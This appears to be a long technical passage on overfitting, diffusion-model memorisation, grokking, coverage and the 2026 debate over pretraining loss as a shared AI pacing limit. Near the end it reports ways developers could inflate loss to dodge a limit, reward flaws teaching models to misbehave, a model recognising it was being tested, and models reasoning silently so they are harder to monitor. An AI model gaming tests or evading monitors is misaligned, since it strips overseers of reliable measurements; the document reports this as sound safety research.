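Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the shortest exact fit predicts almost as well as the best linear model. The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction. Let λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … be the variances along the main directions, and define two effective ranks of what remains after the first k:

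r_k = (sum of λ_i over i > k) / λ_(k+1)

R_k = (sum of λ_i over i > k)² / (sum of λ_i² over i > k)

If the remaining variances are all equal, both ranks are simply the number of remaining directions. Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a fixed constant. Up to constant factors, the noise then adds σ²(k\*/n + n/R_k\*) to the risk. Overfitting is benign if three ratios go to zero as n grows:

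- r_0/n, so that the shortest fit does not lose the signal;
- k\*/n, so that there are enough examples to estimate the weights in the few strong directions;
- n/R_k\*, so that the weak directions far outnumber the examples.

In the earlier case with 1,000 independent features, the last ratio is a favourable 0.1, but r_0/n is 10, and most of the signal is lost.

Now suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten directions with variance 1 and 100,000 directions with variance 0.0001. Then r_0/n is 0.02, and for any b between 1 and 100, k\* is 10 and the noise adds about 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 times σ². The weak parts of any two inputs are nearly at right angles, so the learner can fit the noise in one training label by adding a multiple of that example's weak part to the weights, which hardly changes the predictions for other inputs. Even after all these additions, the noise has little effect on the prediction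 for a new input.

These conditions are strict if the variances stay fixed as n grows. For variances of the form 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)), Bartlett and colleagues show that overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. Benign overfitting is much easier to achieve when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Overfitting that is not benign may still be mild. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by what happens to their risk as n goes to infinity while the problem stays the same.

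| Type | Limit of the excess risk in regression | Limit of the error rate with K equally common classes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Zero | The Bayes risk | Nearest neighbours with k growing like ln n |
| Tempered | Positive but finite | Between the Bayes risk and guessing | One nearest neighbour |
| Catastrophic | Infinite | Guessing, 1 − 1/K | Linear regression with p = n |

They found all three types in kernel regression, which amounts to linear regression on a very large, often infinite, set of features. The variances of these features depend on the kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. With a fixed positive penalty, the fit is benign. Without one, if the kth largest variance falls like 1/k^α, the excess risk is (α − 1)σ², where σ² is the noise variance. An α of 1.1 fails the condition of Bartlett and colleagues, but the excess risk is only a tenth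 of the noise variance. For the Laplace kernel in d dimensions, the excess risk is σ²/d. The smoother Gaussian kernel has variances that fall faster than any power of k, and its overfitting is catastrophic. The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics, but its results matched simulations.

Neural networks trained to an exact fit were tempered. Mallinar and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell animals from vehicles after flipping some of the training labels. As the training set grew, the error on clean test labels levelled off above zero. Across their classification experiments, this error rose roughly one for one with the share of flipped labels. At that rate, exactly fitting data with 1% wrong labels would add about one percentage point of error, which is easy to overlook on a well-labelled benchmark, but 20% wrong labels would add a serious 20 points or so.

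Networks were close to benign when training was stopped early. In a simple regression task, test error nearly reached its lowest possible value early in training, then began to rise once training error fell below the noise level. The older advice against fitting the training data exactly therefore still applies to networks trained on noisy labels, although ignoring it harms prediction less than the textbooks suggested.

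### The same behaviour in a Gaussian process

Zhang and colleagues' networks could fit random labels perfectly, but they still predicted well when trained on true labels. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, reproduced this with a Gaussian process, a prior over functions in which a kernel sets how strongly the values at any two inputs are correlated. The Gaussian process reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. When only some labels were wrong, it still fitted every label, and its predictions on new images were reasonable but got steadily worse as the share of wrong labels rose.

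The marginal likelihood also fell as more labels became wrong, both for the Gaussian process and for a neural network. Unlike the VC dimension, it can therefore be used to distinguish a fit to real structure from a fit to noise. The experiment is strong evidence for Wilson's claim that this behaviour is not unique to neural networks. Wilson calls it benign overfitting, but uses the term more loosely than Bartlett and colleagues do, since the wrong labels clearly did some harm.

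Wilson and Izmailov specify the Gaussian kernel, which overfits catastrophically in Mallinar and colleagues' theory. The two results are compatible because the theory describes what happens as the sample size goes to infinity. In Mallinar and colleagues' simulations, the error rose at larger sample sizes when the inputs had more dimensions, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

### Image generators that must not reach the minimum

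A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Developers train a network to predict the noise they have added to real images, with squared error as the loss. Predicting the noise is equivalent to estimating the clean image, and the best estimate is the average of all the images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability.

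The exact minimiser averages over the training images alone if they are the only possible images. Suppose that each "image" is a single number, the training set is {0, 1}, and the noisy value is 0.4. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the minimiser's estimate is 0.475, a mixture of the two. If the standard deviation is 0.1, 0 is about 22,000 times as probable as 1, and the estimate is almost exactly 0. But if the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, the right estimate at this lower noise level is about 0.4. The exact minimiser therefore pulls every image towards a training image near the end of the process, when little noise remains.

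In regression, an exact fit can be harmless because new inputs rarely fall where the function bends to fit the noise. A diffusion model that has reached the minimum of its training loss moves every sample it generates to a training image, so it can only make copies. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) conclude that memorisation and generalisation are incompatible in these models, and that the theory of benign overfitting doesn't apply to them.

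Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when diffusion models begin to copy their training images. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. For networks with 4 million parameters, image quality peaked after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the size of the training set. Copying began after about 300n steps, where n is the number of training images, or about 150,000 steps for 512 images and 2.5 million for 8,192. Extrapolating this rule suggests that copying starts before quality peaks when there are fewer than about 330 training images.

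Bonnaire and colleagues found that the number of steps before copying begins is proportional to n even when every step uses the whole training set. So seeing each image less often can't be the only reason a larger training set delays copying, although it would explain the results with batches of 512, where copying begins after the network has seen each image about 150,000 times, whatever the value of n. Their explanation is that networks learn smooth functions first. The smooth part of the exact minimiser is nearly the same for any sample, while the part that produces copies is very irregular and takes longer to learn as n grows. They derived the same two timescales for a simplified network that learns only its last layer.

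Doubling the network's width roughly halved both times, so larger networks produce good images sooner but also start copying sooner. Bonnaire and colleagues expect that when n exceeds a threshold that depends on the network, the network cannot store the whole training set and does not copy, however long it is trained.

Marion and Wu confirmed on CIFAR-10 that the time at which memorisation begins is proportional to the size of the training set, using up to 16,384 images and networks of up to 201 million parameters. More data delayed copying and improved the best quality reached before it began. Larger networks also improved quality but brought copying forward, so a simple ratio of capacity to data cannot account for both effects. Standard quality scores, which compare the distribution of generated images with that of real ones, were nearly the same against training and test images even after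 copying had begun, so a developer who monitors only these scores could miss it. The loss on held-out images reveals the copying, and in Bonnaire and colleagues' runs it began to rise before copies appeared.

*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that larger networks keep memorising at larger training-set sizes than smaller networks do. In *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026), models that fill in hidden parts of an image also copied more when trained on fewer images, and some could reconstruct a training image with 95% of it hidden.

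Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that large diffusion models avoid memorising their training data because developers stop training long before copying would begin. This explanation applies to typical images, but Bonnaire and colleagues cite evidence that commercial systems such as Stable Diffusion can reproduce some of their training images. Researchers disagree about which images are most at risk. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds more copying in sparse regions of the data, where a training image has few close neighbours. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) finds that, in synthetic data, models reproduce common kinds of examples earlier than rare ones. The second study measures memorisation by when a training example first appears among the outputs. Even a model that has learned the true distribution would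 produce common examples sooner by chance, which may explain part of the conflict.

### Grokking

Training a diffusion model for too long eventually does harm. But in grokking, test error stays high long after training error reaches zero, and then falls. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered this in *Grokking*, using small networks trained to complete arithmetic tables. In one experiment, a network with about 400,000 parameters learned division modulo 97 from half of the table's 9,312 entries. The symbols representing the numbers carried no information about their values.

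| Optimisation steps | Training accuracy | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Nearly perfect | Near chance |
| 100,000 | Nearly perfect | Just starting to rise |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |

The validation loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 and then fell. A developer who stopped training when it first rose would have kept a network that had not learned to generalise.

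The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. In a task about combining permutations, with 25% to 30% of the table used for training, removing each percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, generalising would take five to eight times as long with 25% of the table as with 30%. With larger training sets, the training and validation curves stayed closer together. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes Power and colleagues tried.

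Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain grokking by the length of the weight vector. Training loss is low for all sufficiently long weight vectors, but test loss is low only within a narrower range of lengths. A network that starts with large weights can fit the training data quickly while its weight vector is still too long, and then drift slowly into this range, so test loss falls long after training loss does. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks.

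A linear model shows how such a drift can work. Suppose the starting weights have a component of length 10 at right angles to every training input, and the true weights have no such component. This component does not affect the training error, so only a penalty can remove it. With λ = 0.001, the penalty shrinks the component in proportion to e^(−0.001t), where t is the number of steps times the step size. The model may fit the training data by t = 10, but the component then still adds about 98 to the squared error on new inputs with unit variance in that direction. The added error falls to 0.01 only at about t = 4,600.

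Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes. They also induced it on arithmetic tasks by adding irrelevant dimensions to the inputs. They suggest that it can occur in any model whose search for a solution is guided by both error and complexity.

A penalty on large weights cannot be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the division experiment. The log loss alone still gave the optimiser a gradient. Other accounts, described earlier, compare the early solution to a glass that relaxes slowly, or attribute the change to the larger volume of parameter space around the solution that generalises. In all these accounts, the network first reaches a solution that is easy to find and later moves to one that predicts better, but they differ on what causes the move.

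## How well next-token loss predicts what a language model can do

A network that groks has a low training error both before and after it learns to generalise, so its developers cannot use training error to detect the change. Developers of large language models usually watch a more informative number, the pretraining loss, which is the average log loss per token on text that the model did not train on. It is a fair estimate of the model's risk under the log loss, but the log loss is still a surrogate, because people want language models to write working programs and answer questions correctly. Among models trained in similar ways, a lower loss usually goes with greater ability. The relationship is much weaker among models that differ in optimiser, penalties or, above all, training after pretraining. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published years of previously secret loss figures while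 disagreeing about whether the measure could serve as a limit on AI development.

### Prediction as compression

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates log loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model reads the first three words and gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.2, its log loss on that word is 1.61. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss over all tokens. An average log loss of 0.76 gives a perplexity of 2.14, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens is 1/2.14, or 47%.

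The total log loss is also the length of a compressed file. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same model. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, divides the piece for the actual first token among the possible second tokens, and so on. A text to which the model gives probability p ends up with a piece of length p. The sender can always identify that piece, and therefore the text, with a binary number of at most log₂(1/p) + 2 bits. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,100 bits at a loss of 0.76 nats per token and about 1,430 bits at 0.99.

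Compressing text well requires ability because any regularity a model can use to predict the text can shorten the file. If a document contains the sentence "37 times 43 is 1591", a model that can predict only that the answer has four digits needs about 13 bits to encode it, while a model that can multiply needs almost none. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of data.

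The log loss differs from what users want in at least two ways. It gives every token the same weight, although a few tokens may decide whether an answer is right. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, raising the probability of one crucial digit from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the average loss by 0.0022. Predicting the layout of the other 999 tokens slightly better lowers it by the same amount. The log loss also rewards a model for imitating its training text, including the errors. If half the answers to some question in that text are wrong, the model with the lowest possible loss gives a wrong answer half the time.

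Theory connects next-token loss to task performance, but only loosely. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the data distribution, which is the model's excess log loss summed over a whole response. By Pinsker's inequality, the model's success rate on a task differs from that of responses drawn from the data by at most √(D/2). If D is 0.02, the two rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. But an excess of only 0.01 nats per token gives a D of 10 over 1,000 tokens. The bound is then 2.2, which is vacuous because two success rates can never differ by more than 1.

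Loss also depends on how confident a model is, as in the ten-case example at the start. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity favours a more confident new model over an old one only if its accuracy rises by a matching amount. Suppose the old model chooses between two tokens, gives its choice a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. Its loss is 0.325. A new model that gives its choice a probability of 0.99 needs an accuracy above 93.1% to have a lower loss, so selecting by loss would reject a new model that is right 93% of the time. The paper also proves that if a compact model of the usual transformer type predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence on which it has very low perplexity but makes a wrong prediction.

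### Where equal loss has meant equal ability

The best evidence that pretraining loss predicts ability comes from models that differ in little besides size and training time. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text and tested checkpoints on twelve tasks. Checkpoints with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On some of the harder tests, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which the scores rose, so a smooth fall in loss can precede a sudden gain in a particular ability.

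*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared about 30 public models from different organisations and found a correlation of about −0.95 between average benchmark score and the number of bits needed per character of text. This is impressive given how much the models differed. But they also covered a wide range of ability, so a correlation this strong can coexist with many errors in ranking two models whose losses are close.

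Both results describe models immediately after pretraining, or compare models whose later training was broadly similar. Neither controls for what a developer can do with a model after pretraining.

### Different models at the same loss

Models with the same loss can also differ in how useful they are for later training. As an extreme example, a table that stored the correct probability of every next token for every context would have the lowest possible loss, but it would have no internal features that a developer could build on to adapt it to sorting emails.

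Hong Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) demonstrated milder versions of this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They used simplified languages so that they would know the lowest possible loss and could check that their models had reached it. The loss stayed at this minimum but performance on later tasks changed when they kept training after the loss had stopped falling, used a larger model, or changed the training algorithm. Among these models, those at flatter minima tended to perform better on later tasks. They also proved that the batch noise in stochastic gradient descent favours flatter minima and that, in one synthetic language, the flattest of the models with minimal loss transfers to the later task.

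This is some of the clearest evidence that flatness matters, since equal loss rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. The objection remains that rescaling a network's weights can change its flatness without changing its predictions. Flatness can be informative here because ordinary training does not produce such badly rescaled networks, but deliberately building one could break the correlation.

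A model with a higher pretraining loss can even turn out better after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found this in some models pretrained with stronger weight decay. A developer who chose the strength of weight decay by pretraining loss would therefore have ended up with a worse fine-tuned model. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) found a similar reversal when it compared two checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model, after the same instruction training. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although the longer pretraining had improved the model before instruction training.

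### The coverage principle

Two models with the same loss can spread their errors differently. One may be slightly wrong about everything, while another is nearly perfect on most prompts and hopeless on a few. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that this spread decides how much a developer can gain from further training, and they define a measure of it. Let π be the distribution of responses in the data and π̂ the model. For a prompt x and a response y drawn from the data,

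Cov_N = the probability that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) is at least N

Despite the name, a low value is good, because it means the model rarely gives a response less than 1/N of that response's probability in the data.

N corresponds to the number of attempts in best-of-N sampling, where the model produces N responses and a checker picks the best, for instance by running each program against tests. If the total probability of correct responses is q, at least one of the N is correct with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. With q = 0.001, this is 63% for 1,000 attempts and 95% for 3,000. A response with probability far below 1/N will almost never appear. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed.

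The same reasoning applies, less rigorously, to reinforcement learning, which makes successful samples more likely. If the model never samples a successful response, there is nothing to reinforce. Chen and colleagues say some form of coverage is thought to be necessary for reinforcement learning, but researchers understand this case less well.

Next-token loss can rank a model that is usually wrong above one that is usually right, as two invented models show. Suppose that the correct responses are exactly those in the data. On every prompt, model A gives these responses a twentieth of their true probability and assigns the rest to wrong ones. Model B matches the data exactly on 99% of prompts, but on the other 1% the probabilities it gives the correct responses are too low by a factor of e^500.

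| | Excess loss per response | Cov_10 | Cov_100 | Success with 1 attempt | With 10 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.0 | 100% | 0% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| Model B | 5.0 | 1% | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Model A has the lower loss but is far worse unless the developer can give it many attempts. The loss is the average of ln(π/π̂), up to a constant that depends only on the data. Cov_N is the share of responses for which this logarithm is at least ln N, and the average does not determine that share.

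It does limit it. Let u = π̂(y|x)/π(y|x), and let D again be the KL divergence, which is the average of −ln u over responses from the data. The average of u is at most 1, so D is at least the average of u − 1 − ln u. This quantity is never negative, and it is at least ln N − 1 whenever u is at most 1/N. Therefore, for N above e,

Cov_N ≤ D / (ln N − 1)

If D is 1 nat, about 60,000 attempts are enough to bring Cov_N down to 10%. But D adds up over the tokens of a response, and at a D of 10 nats the same guarantee needs more than 10^43 attempts. Chen and colleagues show that this growth can be unavoidable, even for a simple model with one parameter. For any learner that outputs a model from the class, there is a data distribution on which D is at least H/(4n) with probability at least 1/4, where H is the response length and n is the number of training examples.

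Real models do much better than the inequality suggests, because coverage generalises faster than the loss. Suppose a model must learn the frequency of a response that occurs with probability 0.001. There is a 37% chance that the response never appears in 1,000 training examples. The maximum-likelihood model then gives it a probability of zero, so the excess loss is infinite. Yet Cov_N is only 0.001 for every N, because the model fails on one response in a thousand and Cov_N counts each failure once, however large the loss.

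A short proof covers any finite list of M models that includes the true distribution. Training by maximum likelihood can return a model with Cov_100 of ε or more only if that model gives the n training responses at least as high a joint probability as the true distribution does. By Markov's inequality, the chance of this is at most the nth power of the average of √u. A share of at least ε of responses has √u ≤ 1/10, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the rest contribute at most √(1 − ε). The average is therefore at most 1 − 0.4ε, and the chance is at most e^(−0.4εn). The union bound then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

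Cov_100 ≤ ln(M/δ) / (0.4n)

With 1,000 models (M) and 10,000 examples (N), the bound is 0.25% at 95% confidence, whether the responses are ten tokens long or ten thousand. Chen and colleagues prove a more general bound, which also tightens as N grows. The simple bound, like the earlier ones based on counting, is useless for a large network if M has to include every possible setting of its parameters.

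Chen and colleagues ran experiments on a small graph-reasoning task. The excess loss at the end of training grew in proportion to sequence length, while coverage did not depend on length. During training, the excess loss fell steadily, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage also predicted best-of-N success better than excess loss did, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not the best one to keep. They propose choosing between checkpoints with a tournament designed to favour good coverage, and in their example it selected better ones.

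These results require the data to contain good responses already, since even perfect coverage of the data does not help with a task the data omit. The main theorem also applies to the exact maximiser of the likelihood, whereas in practice coverage depends on the optimiser too. With one pass of stochastic gradient descent on a simplified model, coverage does depend on sequence length, but normalising the gradients, which loosely resembles what Adam does, removes this dependence.

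### OpenAI's case for perplexity as a shared measure

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI developers adopt shared limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. To support the proposal, OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on its internal source code.

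According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news report, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could usefully reason step by step in writing. Models with a loss below 0.8 brought large advances in computer security and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 solved long-open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further important abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know which. He argues that task-specific benchmarks quickly become too easy, while perplexity has remained informative for years and may give warning of abilities that nobody is testing for.

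The figures support this as a description of the past, but they cannot be used to predict specific abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss; the labels on the scale were all added afterwards.

Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses. One is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. If it is 0.65, a fall from 0.76 to 0.73 removes 27% of the excess loss, but if it is 0.30, the same fall removes under 7%. Another is that each laboratory measures loss on its own data. Average loss also depends on how the text is divided into tokens. If one model splits a file into 250 tokens and another into 200, and both have a total loss of 200 nats, they compress the file equally well, but their average losses are 0.8 and 1.0. Mowshowitz reports a concern that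 OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI says it had little held-out data.

### What reinforcement learning adds at the same loss

A more serious weakness is that OpenAI's loss barely changed while its models improved greatly. Mowshowitz notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from training after pretraining.

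*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied with Anthropic's own losses and made this point the first of three objections to a limit based on loss. To measure ability, Kaplan used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table gives some of the figures reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article. The two companies' losses are not comparable.

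| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
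| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss fell by 0.002, and by another 27 points from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra while the loss fell by 0.141. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. A limit meant to keep abilities below some level needs an upper bound on them.

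Coverage may explain these gains. If a pretrained model solves a problem in one attempt out of 100, reinforcement learning can make that kind of solution its usual response. The model's single-attempt success rate may then rise from 1% to well over half without any change in the pretraining loss, because developers measure that loss before reinforcement learning begins. They also measure it without letting the model reason in writing before each prediction, so the loss doesn't reflect any benefit from that reasoning.

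The same figures also contain evidence in favour of loss. The article gives the loss and score of seven Anthropic models from June to November 2026, including two more internal models with losses of 0.238 and 0.231 and scores of 175.8 and 181.8. Ranking the seven by loss gives the same order as ranking them by score, except that one neighbouring pair is swapped. Loss may therefore be a good guide within one company over a few months, when the training methods used after pretraining change less. But those methods were probably improving too, so the agreement does not show how much of the gain came from pretraining. The gain in score for a given fall in loss also varied. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 the score rose by 4.7 points for a fall of 0.002 in loss, and between Fable 5.2 and the November model it rose by 6.9 points for a fall of 0.012. The independent evaluator METR found something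 similar in OpenAI's figures, where loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026 as before, without a comparable acceleration in the ECI.

Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool and a far better guide to a model's ability than the total computation used in training. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable, used less than 10^26 operations, the threshold in several American AI laws. Kaplan says this is because better algorithms have become the main source of progress.

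### An estimate from 19 open models

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much ability grows when the loss stays the same. The data are 19 reasoning models whose weights are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the log loss of each underlying pretrained model on text written after all the models' training data had been collected, corrected for differences in tokenisers, and fitted the equation

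ECI = a + b × (log loss of the pretrained model) + c × (release date of the final model)

The fit accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. The coefficient c, which measures improvement at a fixed loss, is 6.9 points per year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points per year over the same period, so models with a fixed loss improved 52% as fast, with an interval from 35% to 75%. If the result carried over to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

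Ivanov repeated the calculation with web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, and the result hardly changed. This partly answers another of Ord's criticisms, that OpenAI's code-based measure makes recent models look better than they are because their developers trained them on more code. But the answer applies only to open models, and losses on individual datasets did not always agree closely.

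The 52% estimate comes from a period when developers were free to improve both stages of training. The date in the equation stands for everything except the loss that changed over those 18 months, including better reinforcement learning and longer written reasoning. Under a cap, developers would move money and researchers from pretraining to these methods, so progress at a fixed loss could be faster than the estimate. It could also be slower if the large early gains from reinforcement learning have already been made. Ivanov thinks the trend may not transfer to closed models, especially if a cap left later training as the only way to improve.

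### How a developer could raise the loss without weakening the model

Kaplan's second objection is that a limit would give developers a reason to make their losses look worse. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text containing that letter, but it can be arbitrarily capable otherwise.

A less conspicuous method would be to mix the model's probabilities with a 10% share of a uniform distribution over all tokens. This multiplies the probability of a likely token by about 0.9 and raises its loss by about 0.105. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 would rise to at most 0.866, close to the loss of the much weaker GPT-4.5. Anyone who knew about the mixing could subtract the uniform share and recover the original probabilities exactly.

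An auditor could find such a crude trick, but Kaplan's examples would be harder to spot because developers might have ordinary reasons for them. As 机器之心 reports, they include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding a second objective, and training with a method other than next-token prediction, such as text diffusion. A developer could also let the format of the test data drift away from the format of the training data. None of these changes has to weaken the model after reinforcement learning, and customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. Developers can manipulate capability scores too, but to lower one they have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

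This problem arises only when a rule uses the loss as a limit. Developers who use the loss for their own research have good reason to measure it accurately, and the past correlations between loss and ability come from a period when they used it that way. Those correlations may not hold under a rule that rewards a high loss.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe because a model can learn to misbehave from a flaw in one reward. He offers preliminary evidence from four models that went through later training at the same time. On an automated test in which a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better.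 However, Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could explain some of its good behaviour. Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because it lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has found that its models can do more tasks this way as the loss falls, which makes them harder to monitor.

Kaplan would keep the pretraining loss as an early warning and also measure a model's ability once all training is complete, how well it evades monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures, including those for unreleased models.

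## Shifted data and learned rewards

Evaluators can test a model only on the inputs they have, but users will often supply different ones. Nearly every guarantee described so far assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data, so those guarantees don't cover this change. Training on human feedback adds another difficulty, because the training itself changes the distribution. As developers adjust a language model to score well on a learned measure of quality, its outputs become less like the outputs used to fit that measure.

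### A bound for shifted data

Let P be the distribution of the training data and Q the distribution met in use, and let R_P(h) and R_Q(h) be the error rates of a classifier h under each. For two-class problems and every h in a class H, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + Δ + λ

The term Δ measures how much the inputs have changed, counting only changes that affect how often functions in H disagree with each other. Any two functions in H disagree on some share of the inputs under P and some share under Q, and Δ is the largest difference between these two shares over all pairs. The term λ is the lowest value of R_P(g) + R_Q(g) over all functions g in H.

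The proof compares h with the function g whose error rates under P and Q sum to λ. As with the stand-in models described earlier, R_Q(h) is at most R_Q(g) plus the rate at which h and g disagree under Q. This disagreement rate is at most Δ higher under Q than under P. Since h and g can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, their disagreement rate under P is at most R_P(h) + R_P(g). Adding these up gives the bound. If h has an error rate of 3% on the training distribution, Δ is 0.10 and λ is 0.04, the error rate in use is at most 17%.

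A held-out test can measure R_P(h), but the other two terms are harder to measure. If H has a finite VC dimension, unlabelled inputs from both distributions are enough to estimate Δ. The estimate is useless for a class of large networks that can produce any labelling of the combined sample. Such a class contains two functions that disagree on every sampled input from Q and on none from P, so the estimate is 1 even if P and Q are the same.

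Measuring λ requires labels from Q, which developers usually lack. Suppose papayas on a second island have the same mix of colour and softness as those on the first, but every combination that means "tasty" on one island means "not tasty" on the other. Then Δ is zero, yet a perfect predictor for the first island is always wrong on the second. λ equals 1 and accounts for all of this error, but developers could not detect it without tasting papayas from the second island.

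*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a related bound with one term for a change in the inputs and another for a change in the labels given the input. The input term uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. If a new camera adds a faint mark to every photograph, this distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous, even if the mark affects no predictions.

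### Equal test accuracy, different behaviour elsewhere

A shift can also reveal differences between models that perform equally well on the training distribution. In the earlier linear example, many weight vectors satisfied w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. If every input is a multiple of (1, 2), they all give the same predictions, so held-out data from the same source cannot distinguish them. But the solutions that three optimisers reached give different predictions for the input (1, 0).

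D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors with similar held-out error. They distinguish this from cases where the training data favour a misleading feature. For example, one classifier was trained on photographs in which doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions. The most accurate predictor on those photographs has to use the marks, so every well-trained model will share the fault. In an underspecified problem, at least one of the equally accurate models relies on the right features, but the training criterion does not favour it over the others.

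D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model, in which β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. The difference is 0.2 per day when β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also when β = 0.7 and D = 2. But at the peak, 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and 4.5% in the second. When they fitted such a model by gradient descent, its forecast depended on the starting value of D.

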